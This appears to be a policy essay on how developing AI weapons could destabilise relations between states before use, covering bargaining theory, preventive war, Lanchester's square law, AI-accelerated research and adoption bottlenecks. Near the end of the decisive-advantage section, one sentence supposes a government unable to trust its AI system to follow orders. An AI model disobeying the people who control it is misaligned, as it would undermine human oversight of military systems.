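# How developing AI weapons can destabilise relations between states before the weapons are used

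## What it means for a weapon to destabilise before it is used

Militaries use artificial intelligence in a growing range of equipment, from drones that find their own targets to software that sorts intelligence for commanders. Most public argument over these systems is about whether they can tell a soldier from a civilian in war, and who is responsible for their mistakes. Strategists also worry about the period before the weapons are used, when one state is still building them and its rivals are trying to work out their effects. States bargain with the expected result of a war in mind, so a weapon that changes that expectation also changes what each side can demand in peacetime. These demands can start to change years before anyone fires the weapon.

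### Bargaining in the shadow of a war

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of this bargaining. Fighting causes losses on both sides, so two governments that foresee how a war would end should both prefer a settlement that gives the same result without those losses. In Fearon's example, two players must divide 100 dollars. They can agree on a split, or each can pay 20 dollars to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth 30 dollars on average to each player (half of 100, less 20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than 30. In general, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability *p*, and the losses from fighting, as shares of what is at stake, would be *a* for A and *b* for B. Both states then prefer any peaceful settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

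Suppose A and B are dividing 100 dollars, and a war would give the winner everything but cost each side 20 dollars. At even odds, fighting is worth 30 dollars to each, so both prefer an even split. If A acquires a weapon that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, fighting becomes worth 60 dollars to A and nothing to B. A can then insist on at least 60 dollars, 10 more than an even split would give it. A weapon can also change the bargain without changing the odds. If the odds stay even but robots replace A's soldiers and cut A's cost of war from 20 dollars to 5, A will refuse anything under 45 dollars, and the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war shrinks from 40 dollars to 25. Fearon suggested that bluff and misjudgement are harder to overcome when this range is small.

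All this assumes that both sides know the odds. They may not while a weapon is still in testing, because only the developer has seen the trials, and it may have reason to exaggerate or hide what it has. If each player in the example were sure of winning, each would demand at least 80 dollars, and no split could satisfy both.

While state A is developing its weapon, state B can compare the terms it has today with the worse terms it will get later. A cannot credibly promise not to use its new advantage, a difficulty theorists call a commitment problem. B can therefore be alarmed even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger.

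B fears a power shift, which is a change in how two states would fare if they fought, and so in what each can demand without fighting. Some power shifts are gradual, as when one economy outgrows another, while others are sudden. Levy, in *Preventive War*, gives the example of the Trans-Siberian Railway, which was going to suddenly increase the force Russia could bring to East Asia and contributed to Japan's decision to go to war in 1904. He also lists technological breakthroughs as a source of sudden shifts. Governments often cause such shifts deliberately. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment, though theorists had tended to treat economic growth as the cause.

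### Autonomous weapons and AI weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, a definition close to the Pentagon's own. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars on its own from the early 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Diplomats took much longer to agree on wording. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva adopted by consensus a text that covers any combination of weapons and other components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that the word "capable" makes this text broad. In a network where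 any of several sensors might feed any of several launchers, it may not be possible to determine in advance which components make up the weapon.

Autonomous weapons are hard to define partly because people want a yes-or-no answer. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that the useful question is "How autonomous is it?" During the Vietnam War, American bombs steered themselves onto bridges that people had picked out. The Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns, both in service since the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person could. Systems differ in how much discretion they have over their targets, which depends on human choices as well as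 on engineering.

A government can easily reverse its choices about how much autonomy to allow a weapon, and this matters for stability. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023, however, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to engage, so, as Just Security observes, a potentially autonomous weapon is used as a semi-autonomous one. A rival can count such drones, but it can't easily verify the operating rules or be sure that they would still apply after the first week of a war. Altmann and Sauer (2017) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that adding autonomy is largely a matter of software. A cautious rival will therefore plan for what the drone could do after an update, and even a sincere policy of restraint may do little to reassure it.

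The wider term "AI weapon" covers any military system whose advantage depends on AI, including autonomous weapons and AI for finding targets, command, missile defence or cyber operations. It would include, for example, software that picks out mobile missile launchers in satellite images and passes their positions to a human commander. Horowitz and Kahn would object to calling this a weapon. They insist that systems which recommend targets belong to a separate stage of military operations, in which people decide what to attack before anyone employs a weapon. That distinction is right for writing rules about who may fire a weapon, but it is less useful to a rival worried about the outcome of a war. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that plentiful sensors, AI processing of the data and precise conventional missiles may together put mobile nuclear forces at risk.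 The AI in that combination would not need to fire anything.

Development here means research, testing, production and fielding, but not use in combat. It includes organisational work, such as setting up the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, as well as engineering. An internal memo has set near-term deadlines for the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

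### Stability, and two reasons to attack early

Strategic stability is a condition in which no state has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more arms, but the term is also used in other ways. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START nuclear talks, distinguished three uses (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). The narrowest covers only nuclear weapons. It combines crisis stability, which means that states have no incentive to use them first, with arms-race stability, which means that they have no incentive to build more. Altmann and Sauer apply both parts to conventional forces. This has a precedent in the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe, which was meant to eliminate the capability for surprise attack.

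Cold War missiles illustrate crisis stability. When the superpowers put several independently aimed warheads on one missile, fear of a first strike rose sharply. So did the pressure to launch on warning, in the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads arrived, which leaves a government almost no time to find out whether the warning is false. Arms-race stability concerns a slower process, in which states respond to each other's weapons programmes with their own. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in a 1985 definition that Altmann and Sauer quote, called a deployment destabilising if it was likely to make the other side deploy weapons in reply, and the first side then respond with a still larger deployment. Each kind of instability can worsen the other. The multiple-warhead missile came out of an arms race and made crises more dangerous, while fear of a first strike encouraged states to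 build nuclear submarines.

All of this can happen without hostile intent. In a security dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, and they respond with measures of their own. For example, a state that builds missile defences purely to protect its cities also weakens its neighbour's ability to retaliate, so the neighbour builds more missiles.

A state that feels threatened may attack early for one of two reasons. In a preventive attack, it strikes now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. The standard case is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no bomb and Israel wanted to stop it from getting one. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it thinks the other side is about to. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians disagree about how close Egypt was to attacking. Levy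 distinguishes the two by motive. A state that pre-empts does not want a war but believes one is imminent, whereas a state that attacks preventively wants a war soon because it expects a worse one later. A state's outward behaviour can mislead observers about its motive. German leaders in 1914 wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger, yet insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would take the blame.

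Developing a weapon most directly encourages preventive attack, because a state's motive for such an attack is a forecast that its rival will grow stronger, even if the rival has no forces ready to move. Development can also make pre-emptive attack more likely later, if the weapons that enter service give an advantage to whoever shoots first. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power are the mechanism behind both.

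### A narrow claim and a broad one

The claim that developing AI weapons destabilises relations comes in two forms, and they need different evidence.

The narrow version of the argument concerns drones, swarms and targeting software roughly like those that exist now. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) defend this version in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They argue that autonomous weapons make "low intensity" conflicts between well-matched rivals more likely, and that these conflicts can escalate. They also argue that the weapons reduce the domestic backlash against a war of aggression on a much weaker opponent. In Fearon's terms, at least the second effect lowers the cost of war rather than changing the odds of winning it. Neither effect requires AI that outperforms people, so they contend that their argument rests on fewer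 assumptions than warnings about superintelligence do.

The broad form concerns advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Such AI might improve every weapon a state owns by speeding up design, planning, intelligence and cyber operations together. The resulting power shift and uncertainty could both be far larger than with drones alone. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that uncertainty about AI's military value is inherent and will probably last, since even experts disagree about current capabilities and some of the research is secret. It concludes that states would do better to seek stability through cooperation than to chase dominance. That may be sound advice, but uncertainty can also discourage cooperation, because a government that cannot rule out a huge gap in power may decide to act as if one were coming.

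Evidence for the narrow form comes partly from the battlefield. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous and that can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. Four months later, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with drones that could carry on after losing their radio link, although Just Security notes that operators had still selected the final target groups. Analysts can study what such weapons achieved and what they cost. Evidence for the broad form consists of forecasts, historical comparisons and the record of AI in civilian work, all of which are weaker support for a claim about war.

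Evidence for one form also doesn't carry over easily to the other. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the debate over autonomous weapons and the debate over the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) are about different problems. Software on board a weapon has to be narrow and well bounded. They write that it is not yet clear what large language models would add to an autonomous weapon, and that including one would greatly increase the testing needed to show that the weapon works. Rapid progress in general-purpose models is therefore poor evidence that drones are improving at the same pace. A successful drone swarm also does little to show that advanced AI would let one state overpower another.

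### Development and use

Many well-known objections to AI weapons concern their use. Before making their strategic case, Altmann and Sauer review the objections that machines cannot reliably distinguish combatants from civilians, that no one may be legally responsible when machines kill unlawfully, and that leaving the decision to kill to an algorithm offends human dignity. Some dangers to stability also arise only when a system is operating. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the bypassing of human checks on escalation.

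Better engineering would reduce most of those dangers, but it would not remove the effects of development and could make them worse. A weapon that never misidentified a target and never malfunctioned would be more formidable, so a rival would have more reason to fear its arrival. Some legal remedies are limited in the same way. A rule that a person must approve every strike might prevent certain wrongful deaths, but it would reduce the power shift only to the extent that it slowed the weapon down or limited the number one side could operate at once.

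Developing a weapon can have effects even if the weapon never works, because other states react to the capability they expect. Fear of an Iraqi nuclear capability was, as Levy recounts, a primary rationale that American leaders gave for the 2003 war, and Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme. Such expectations don't always lead to war. The United States took no military action to stop the Soviet Union, and later China, from getting the bomb. Combat can also affect how governments plan in peacetime, because a drone's performance in one war is evidence for every government that might face it in the next.

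Destabilisation begins when one state starts an AI weapons programme and its rivals expect, rightly or wrongly, that it will open a gap in military power. The rivals respond while they still can, by attacking, by sabotage, by building weapons of their own or by readying their nuclear forces to launch sooner. Those responses give at least one state a stronger reason to strike first or arm faster, which makes relations less stable before anyone uses the weapon.

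## How AI could open a large gap between militaries

How alarmed a rival becomes depends on how large a military gap it expects. AI could widen the gap by letting a state field more weapons for its money, find enemy forces while hiding its own, plan faster and break into enemy computers. It could also speed up the research behind all of these. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines each of these advantages except faster research. The study, published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, divides warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

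The RAND team mainly asks which side of each competition AI will favour. The gap between two states also depends on which exploits the change first. If AI favours large numbers of cheap aircraft, a state that builds them early gains an advantage over a rival that keeps buying a few expensive ones, but loses it once the rival catches up.

### Cheap mass and Lanchester's square law

For decades the Pentagon has preferred a few excellent weapons to many ordinary ones. An F-35 fighter costs about $80 million, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a summary of the RAND study. Removing the pilot makes aircraft much cheaper. An autonomous aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile without training anyone to fly it. The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs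 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie.

The team uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition that dates from the First World War, to work out how many ordinary aircraft it takes to beat an excellent one. Suppose Blue has *B* aircraft, each able to destroy *b* enemy aircraft an hour, and Red has *R* aircraft, each able to destroy *r*. Red then loses *b* × *B* aircraft an hour, and Blue loses *r* × *R*. In a University of Oxford lecture, the mathematician Niall MacKay divides one rate by the other, adds up the losses over the battle, and finds that *b* × *B*² − *r* × *R*² stays constant. If it is positive, Red runs out of aircraft first.

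A side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because each extra aircraft adds to its side's fire and also gives the enemy one more target to deal with.

The RAND team's historical example is Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter. It was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang, a propeller plane. Under the law, three Mustangs for every jet were enough to cancel that advantage, because nine is the square of three. If the Mustangs outnumbered the jets 15 to one, they would have 25 times the jets' fighting strength (15² divided by nine). Each jet would have to be 225 times as lethal as a Mustang to make that fight even. The RAND analysts suggest that nine to one is about the best advantage in quality a side can get against a sophisticated opponent.

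The same arithmetic favours cheap autonomous aircraft. In a modern version of the example, one air force has 300 jets, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, and the other has 950 drones. The jets' fighting strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. If RAND's cost ratio applied to this contest, the three drones needed to match each jet would together cost about 64 per cent as much as the jet. An air force that spent as much on drones as its opponent spent on jets would have almost two and a half times the fighting strength. In the past, a side that relied on numbers had to outspend its opponent to make up for lower quality.

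Greater numbers might overcome an even larger edge in quality. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* discusses an older RAND analysis in which Chinese aircraft faced a 27-to-1 disadvantage. If that figure measures lethality, a force slightly more than five times as large would cancel it. The article concludes that China would not need to match American quality, because its numbers would suffice once its aircraft were close enough.

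Until recently, the supply of trained people and reliable radio links limited how many drones a military could use at once. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, reported after a visit to Ukraine that most drones there were remotely piloted and useless without a link to their operators, so both sides had turned to jamming. Under the square law, jamming half of a drone fleet cuts its fighting strength to a quarter. A state whose drones could operate without a link would keep its full strength under jamming, giving it an advantage over an enemy with the same number of remotely piloted drones.

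The law also magnifies differences in manufacturing. If two states have equally good drones but one builds twice as many, it has four times the fighting strength. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects production of cheap, accurate weapons to accelerate. Such weapons might help attackers as well as defenders. Cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather troops for an assault, but Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, argues that drone swarms can make offensives workable again if commanders have a clear plan for using them. He explores how American forces might use swarms this way in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea. A neighbour would have more reason to fear a swarm that could help take territory than one that could only defend it.

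### What the square law assumes

Lanchester's square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, that each one switches to a new target as soon as it destroys the last, and that quality stays constant throughout the battle. It leaves out reinforcements, retreat, supplies and surprise. If the aircraft could only fight a series of duels, extra numbers would not let one side concentrate its fire, and fighting strength would be quality times number. The 300 jets would then beat the 950 drones, with a fighting strength of 2,700 against 950. Matching each jet would take nine drones, which together would cost nearly twice as much as the jet at RAND's cost ratio.

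Horwood, MacKay and Price checked the law against data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not obey it. They found a consistent asymmetry between attack and defence, which they say the usual emphasis on massing forces has obscured. This seriously weakens the RAND example, which is about air combat. Cheaper aircraft would still help whoever had them, but the advantage could be much smaller than the one calculated by squaring the numbers. Drones that shared their sensor data and divided up targets automatically might fit the law's assumptions better than human pilots did, but data from past campaigns can't show whether they would.

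Davis also draws on the salvo equations, which the American naval officer Wayne Hughes developed for missile fights between ships. In these equations, the defender shoots down part of each salvo and only the remaining missiles do damage. If a ship can intercept 20 missiles at once and sinks after two hits, a salvo of 20 does no damage but a salvo of 22 sinks it. Cheap weapons might therefore make little difference until there are enough of them to overwhelm a defence. This makes the gap hard to forecast, because a small error in counting drones or interceptors can reverse the expected result.

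### Finding and hiding

Having many weapons is of little use to a military that cannot find its targets. AI seems to favour the side doing the searching, because it can combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can. But Burdette and colleagues expect the fog of war to persist, and perhaps thicken, because AI can also manage deception. They imagine "fog of war machines" that would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, move troops when no satellite was overhead and generate fake radio traffic. The machines might also reveal some real units if that would add to the enemy's confusion. Successful deceptions such as the phantom armies before D-Day often depended on talented amateurs, according to ScienceBlog. An AI could run such operations all the time.

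Deception can also make an enemy see an attack that is not happening. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) illustrates this with the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a computer fills American warning screens with nonexistent Soviet missiles.

The RAND team argues for the hider partly on the grounds that combining data from many sensors into a single picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. On its own this is weak evidence about war, because a commander needs only a picture accurate enough to aim with. Delivery companies face NP-hard problems when they plan routes, and good approximations are enough for them. The team's better argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. If a satellite image shows 100 identical shapes and 90 are decoys, processing the same image faster may not reveal which ten are real.

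Cheap decoys could limit the gap, since a poor state can use them to confuse a much richer one. They would do less to protect airfields, ports and factories, whose positions an enemy already knows. Searching and hiding matter most for mobile nuclear missiles, which rely on concealment to survive.

### Faster command

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a two-week trial of AI in command at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. The AI system produced plans in less than a minute, and evaluators rated 97 per cent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. However, the vendor had cleaned and organised the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

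The Pentagon has since put similar tools into service. Its Agent Network, launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns the results into options for commanders within seconds. People still select the targets. According to *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, AI can cut the time for some decisions from days to minutes.

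The military advantage of faster planning depends on how long everything else takes. If a squadron needs two hours to fly a mission, refuel and rearm, cutting planning from 19 minutes to one shortens the whole cycle by 13 per cent, from 139 minutes to 121. The gain is much larger when the weapons are already in position and planning causes most of the delay, as when a missile battery has to switch targets before an enemy unit moves away.

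Burdette and colleagues think that mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, will survive because the main constraint on command is information. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and better software helps both without removing that difference. They therefore expect neither the brilliant AI general that some enthusiasts imagine directing everything, nor the swarms that others imagine making all their own decisions.

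AI could allow militaries to run smaller headquarters. Richards and Arrington argue that smaller staffs could disperse more easily and would give off fewer signals for an enemy to detect. They also warn that a small staff may not cope if it loses a key officer or its network connection during a crisis, so a military that cut too many staff might be weaker in a war despite being more efficient in exercises.

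Faster planning also does not guarantee that a campaign achieves its political aim. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) argues that strategic air power failed in the war on Iran even with help from AI. If so, choosing and striking targets quickly was not enough to make an opponent give in, which a state needs to turn an advantage in war into better terms in peacetime.

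### Cyber operations

Attackers currently have an advantage in cyberspace because they need to find only one flaw among millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. The RAND team thinks AI could start to reverse this. If AI tools helped programmers remove most flaws before anyone installed the software, attackers would have much less to exploit. The team also warns that AI security tools are themselves targets, since an intruder who took over the program that monitors a network could gain access to all of it.

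This relatively hopeful judgement concerns software not yet written. Militaries will keep using a lot of older code for years, and a state with better AI could search its rivals' systems for flaws while repairing its own. Even if defence gains the advantage in the long run, there could first be a dangerous period in which one state is much more exposed than another.

A cyber advantage could also multiply the others. Under the square law, an intrusion that grounds half of an enemy's drones reduces their fighting strength to a quarter, just as jamming half of them would. The attacker might achieve this without building any more drones of its own. But the attacker could not be sure beforehand that the intrusion would work, since the enemy might at any time find and fix the flaw it exploits.

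### Faster research and the value of a lead

The RAND competitions are about how militaries use AI. AI can also help invent and design the next generation of weapons, which could produce the largest gaps, because a lead in research is worth more when research moves faster.

Suppose two states follow the same path of progress, with one 12 months ahead. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is two doublings ahead and four times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is four doublings ahead and 16 times as capable, although the rival is still only a year behind. In general, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2 to the power *L*/*d* times as capable when capability doubles every *d* months. The table shows the leader's capability as a multiple of its rival's.

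| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |

If the number of drones a given budget can buy is what doubles, the square law widens the gap further. A state with four times as many drones of equal quality would have 16 times the fighting strength. But some improvements soon stop mattering in war. A missile that already lands within a metre of its target gains little from landing within a centimetre.

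AI progress has recently sped up, at least at one leading developer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work inside the American company Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research.

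When progress is twice as fast, a 12-month lead covers as much of it as a 24-month lead did before. But outsiders may struggle to tell how fast the leader is moving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A foreign government trying to estimate the gap would have even less evidence.

A more capable AI model does not automatically give a state more military power. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, whereas an army faces an enemy who is trying to disrupt its plans. A state also has to turn a better model into weapons, test them, build them in quantity and train units to use them. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks in that process. A new cyber tool might be ready within days of a better model's arrival, while a new drone still has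 to be manufactured. A lead in AI would therefore probably show up first in cyber operations and planning, and only later in the number of aircraft a state could send to war.

### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

Some writers think advanced AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could get its way against all rivals and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied it to rivalry between the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991.

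A large gap between militaries could open if AI becomes able to do the work of AI researchers. Its developer could run many copies at once to build a better AI, which would do the research even faster. The state could then use these AIs for weapons design, robotics and cyber operations, and make decades' worth of progress in a few years. A rival only months behind in AI may face weapons far more advanced than its own.

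Some military scholars also expect AI to transform war. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human abilities within about a decade and predicts an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought and war. Mitre and Predd are more cautious in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. They write that AI could soon match or exceed people in nearly all economically and militarily significant domains, but that increasingly advanced AI will transform militaries whether or not companies cross any particular threshold.

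A lead in AI becomes decisive only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose that every generation doubles capability and halves the time needed for the next, so that the first takes 12 months, the second six and the third three. A rival on the same path but six months behind is one generation behind after the first year. Shortly after month 23, the leader has completed five generations and the rival only one, a 16-fold gap in capability, though the rival is still just six months behind. If each generation instead took twice as long as the last, the two would spend most of their time on the same generation. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments could slow progress in this way. METR's findings support the claim that AI already speeds up AI research, but doubling the pace of research would fall far short of producing a new generation every few weeks.

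The leader must also be able to turn its designs into working weapons quickly. Building even a perfectly designed drone takes metal, motors and explosives, and engineers have to test it in real weather against real defences. Aschenbrenner expects AI-run robots to speed up this industrial stage too. If they cannot, a state with better designs could still lose to one with more factories, as the Me 262 example suggests.

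The RAND team's findings are also evidence against an overwhelming advantage. If nine to one is about the largest advantage in quality a side can achieve, a rival can offset it with a force three times as large. People who believe in a decisive advantage can reply that this limit comes from wars between industrial powers with similar technology, while they have in mind a gap of decades. The comparison with 1991 only partly supports them, because the coalition had better technology but also a very large force, which it had months to assemble. The RAND point about missing information is harder to answer, because decades of progress in analysis alone would not let a commander know what is inside an unseen tunnel.

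A decisive advantage would also have to work against every rival at once, including those with nuclear weapons, and last long enough to use before others copied the technology. That is easier to imagine if one state controls the development of advanced AI. A 2025 RAND study of eight scenarios for the long-term effects of such AI on world politics accordingly treats the degree of centralisation as a key variable. Finally, the leading state would have to control its own AI. A government that could not trust a system to follow orders would have to limit the system's access to weapons and networks, and would lose much of the speed that was supposed to make the advantage decisive.

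## What keeps the gap small or short-lived

A new drone or a better AI model gives a state a military advantage only once its forces can use it, and only until rivals copy or counter it. The leading state can try to delay copying by refusing to sell its rivals what they need, above all advanced chips. That may prolong the gap, but it may also alarm the rivals.

### Who can adopt a new weapon

Armies often fail to benefit from inventions that they know about and could afford. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains this with his adoption-capacity theory. Who gains from a military innovation depends on how much it costs to buy or build, and on how far an armed force must change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. High costs favour rich states, while a need for deep organisational change favours forces that can reorganise easily, which may be neither the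 richest nor the most experienced.

The innovations studied in *The Diffusion of Military Power* differ in how much money and organisational change they required. Aircraft carriers were expensive and forced navies to learn a new way of fighting, so most navies bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers instead of building their own. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required little reorganisation. They widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else until falling costs allowed more states to acquire them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

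Small drones cost little, but using them well may require an army to reorganise around them. If so, the theory implies that the advantage will go to whoever reorganises fastest. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but their government will be slow to use them, while China will make them later but adopt them faster. Slow adoption would shrink an American lead, but a difference in adoption speed could also open a gap between two states with the same technology.

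### Eight bottlenecks in the American military

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, used autonomous drones as a case study of what slows the American military down. Two of the eight bottlenecks he identified, technical problems and industrial capacity, concern the machines. A small drone cannot carry the computing power that good AI needs. The best object-detection models perform about 30 per cent worse on hardware of that size than in the laboratory. The United States also depends on China for batteries and rare earths. One manufacturer said that building drones in America costs 100 times as much because the government limits Chinese components in weapons.

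Culture is a third bottleneck. Steckler concludes that the military resists new methods and then clings to the ones it has chosen. In Iraq in 2006, an Army brigade paired Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander said that this raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95. The Army later tried the same pairing with the Shadow, an ageing drone that could not fly in some weather that Apaches could. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war, but the Army kept the programme going until 2025, and Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing.

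Bureaucracy and politics slow purchases. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed the purchasing process. Congress has also repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk surveillance drones and spending the savings on a model better suited to a battlefield full of jamming.

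The remaining bottlenecks are testing, integration into units and human oversight. The Fire Scout, an unmanned naval helicopter, first flew about a year after the Navy ordered it, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until six years later. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. A faster drone would not shorten the wait for human permission to fire, which pilots reported was about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

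Much of the delay depends on peace, which limits how much it can reassure a rival. Steckler expects that a total war with a country such as China would remove political obstacles first, then bureaucratic ones, and would change military culture once the losses became clear. Missing components and the hardest technical problems would remain. Haste would also create new problems. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into service in the Second World War and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy.

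The same institutions have adopted software much faster than drones. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision raised the number of targets American forces could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, to the Pentagon's Maven targeting system raised it to 5,000. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier AI on its most secret networks to eight, although War on the Rocks points out that it did not expand its capacity to evaluate the models to match. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to expect a small gap in drones than in planning or intelligence. The evidence for slow adoption also comes mainly from the American military, and is little guide to how quickly China's would adopt the same tools.

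### Copying complex weapons and cheap ones

How long a lead lasts also depends on how hard the weapon is to imitate. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts to match a rival's weapon. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made every existing one obsolete, and Germany matched it within three to five years. China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. Chinese hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft, but twenty years after the programme began, the J-20 still lacked its intended engines and was inferior to the American F-22.

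Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and a fault in one can impair the others. Three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch are enough to make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such faults is tacit: engineers acquire it through experience and cannot fully write it down. When the United States needed more Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had gone, and relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

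The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that governments would not need export controls if technical barriers alone were enough. It adds that the arms trade also spreads technology, which Gilli and Gilli discuss only briefly. Their evidence on the J-20 stops in 2019 and rests partly on anonymous sources, so we cannot use it to judge how far behind Chinese fighters are today. But it does show that a state can steal a design and still have most of the work to do.

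Cheap drones are much easier to copy. The American LUCAS attack drone is a reverse-engineered version of Iran's Shahed. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Gilli and Gilli expected unmanned aircraft to become about as sophisticated and costly as crewed ones, and therefore hard to copy too. They may still be right about robotic fighters, but LUCAS shows that a useful long-range weapon can be simple enough for a tiny company to copy.

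### Copying AI models

An AI model is harder to invent than a Shahed drone but can be easier to copy. Someone who steals a drone's blueprint still has to build the drone, while a stolen model is a file that will run on any sufficiently powerful computer. Often there is no need to steal one, because some developers, including DeepSeek in China, publish their models for anyone to download. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used DeepSeek's model to generate military simulations, and smaller states that could never afford to train their own model can now license one.

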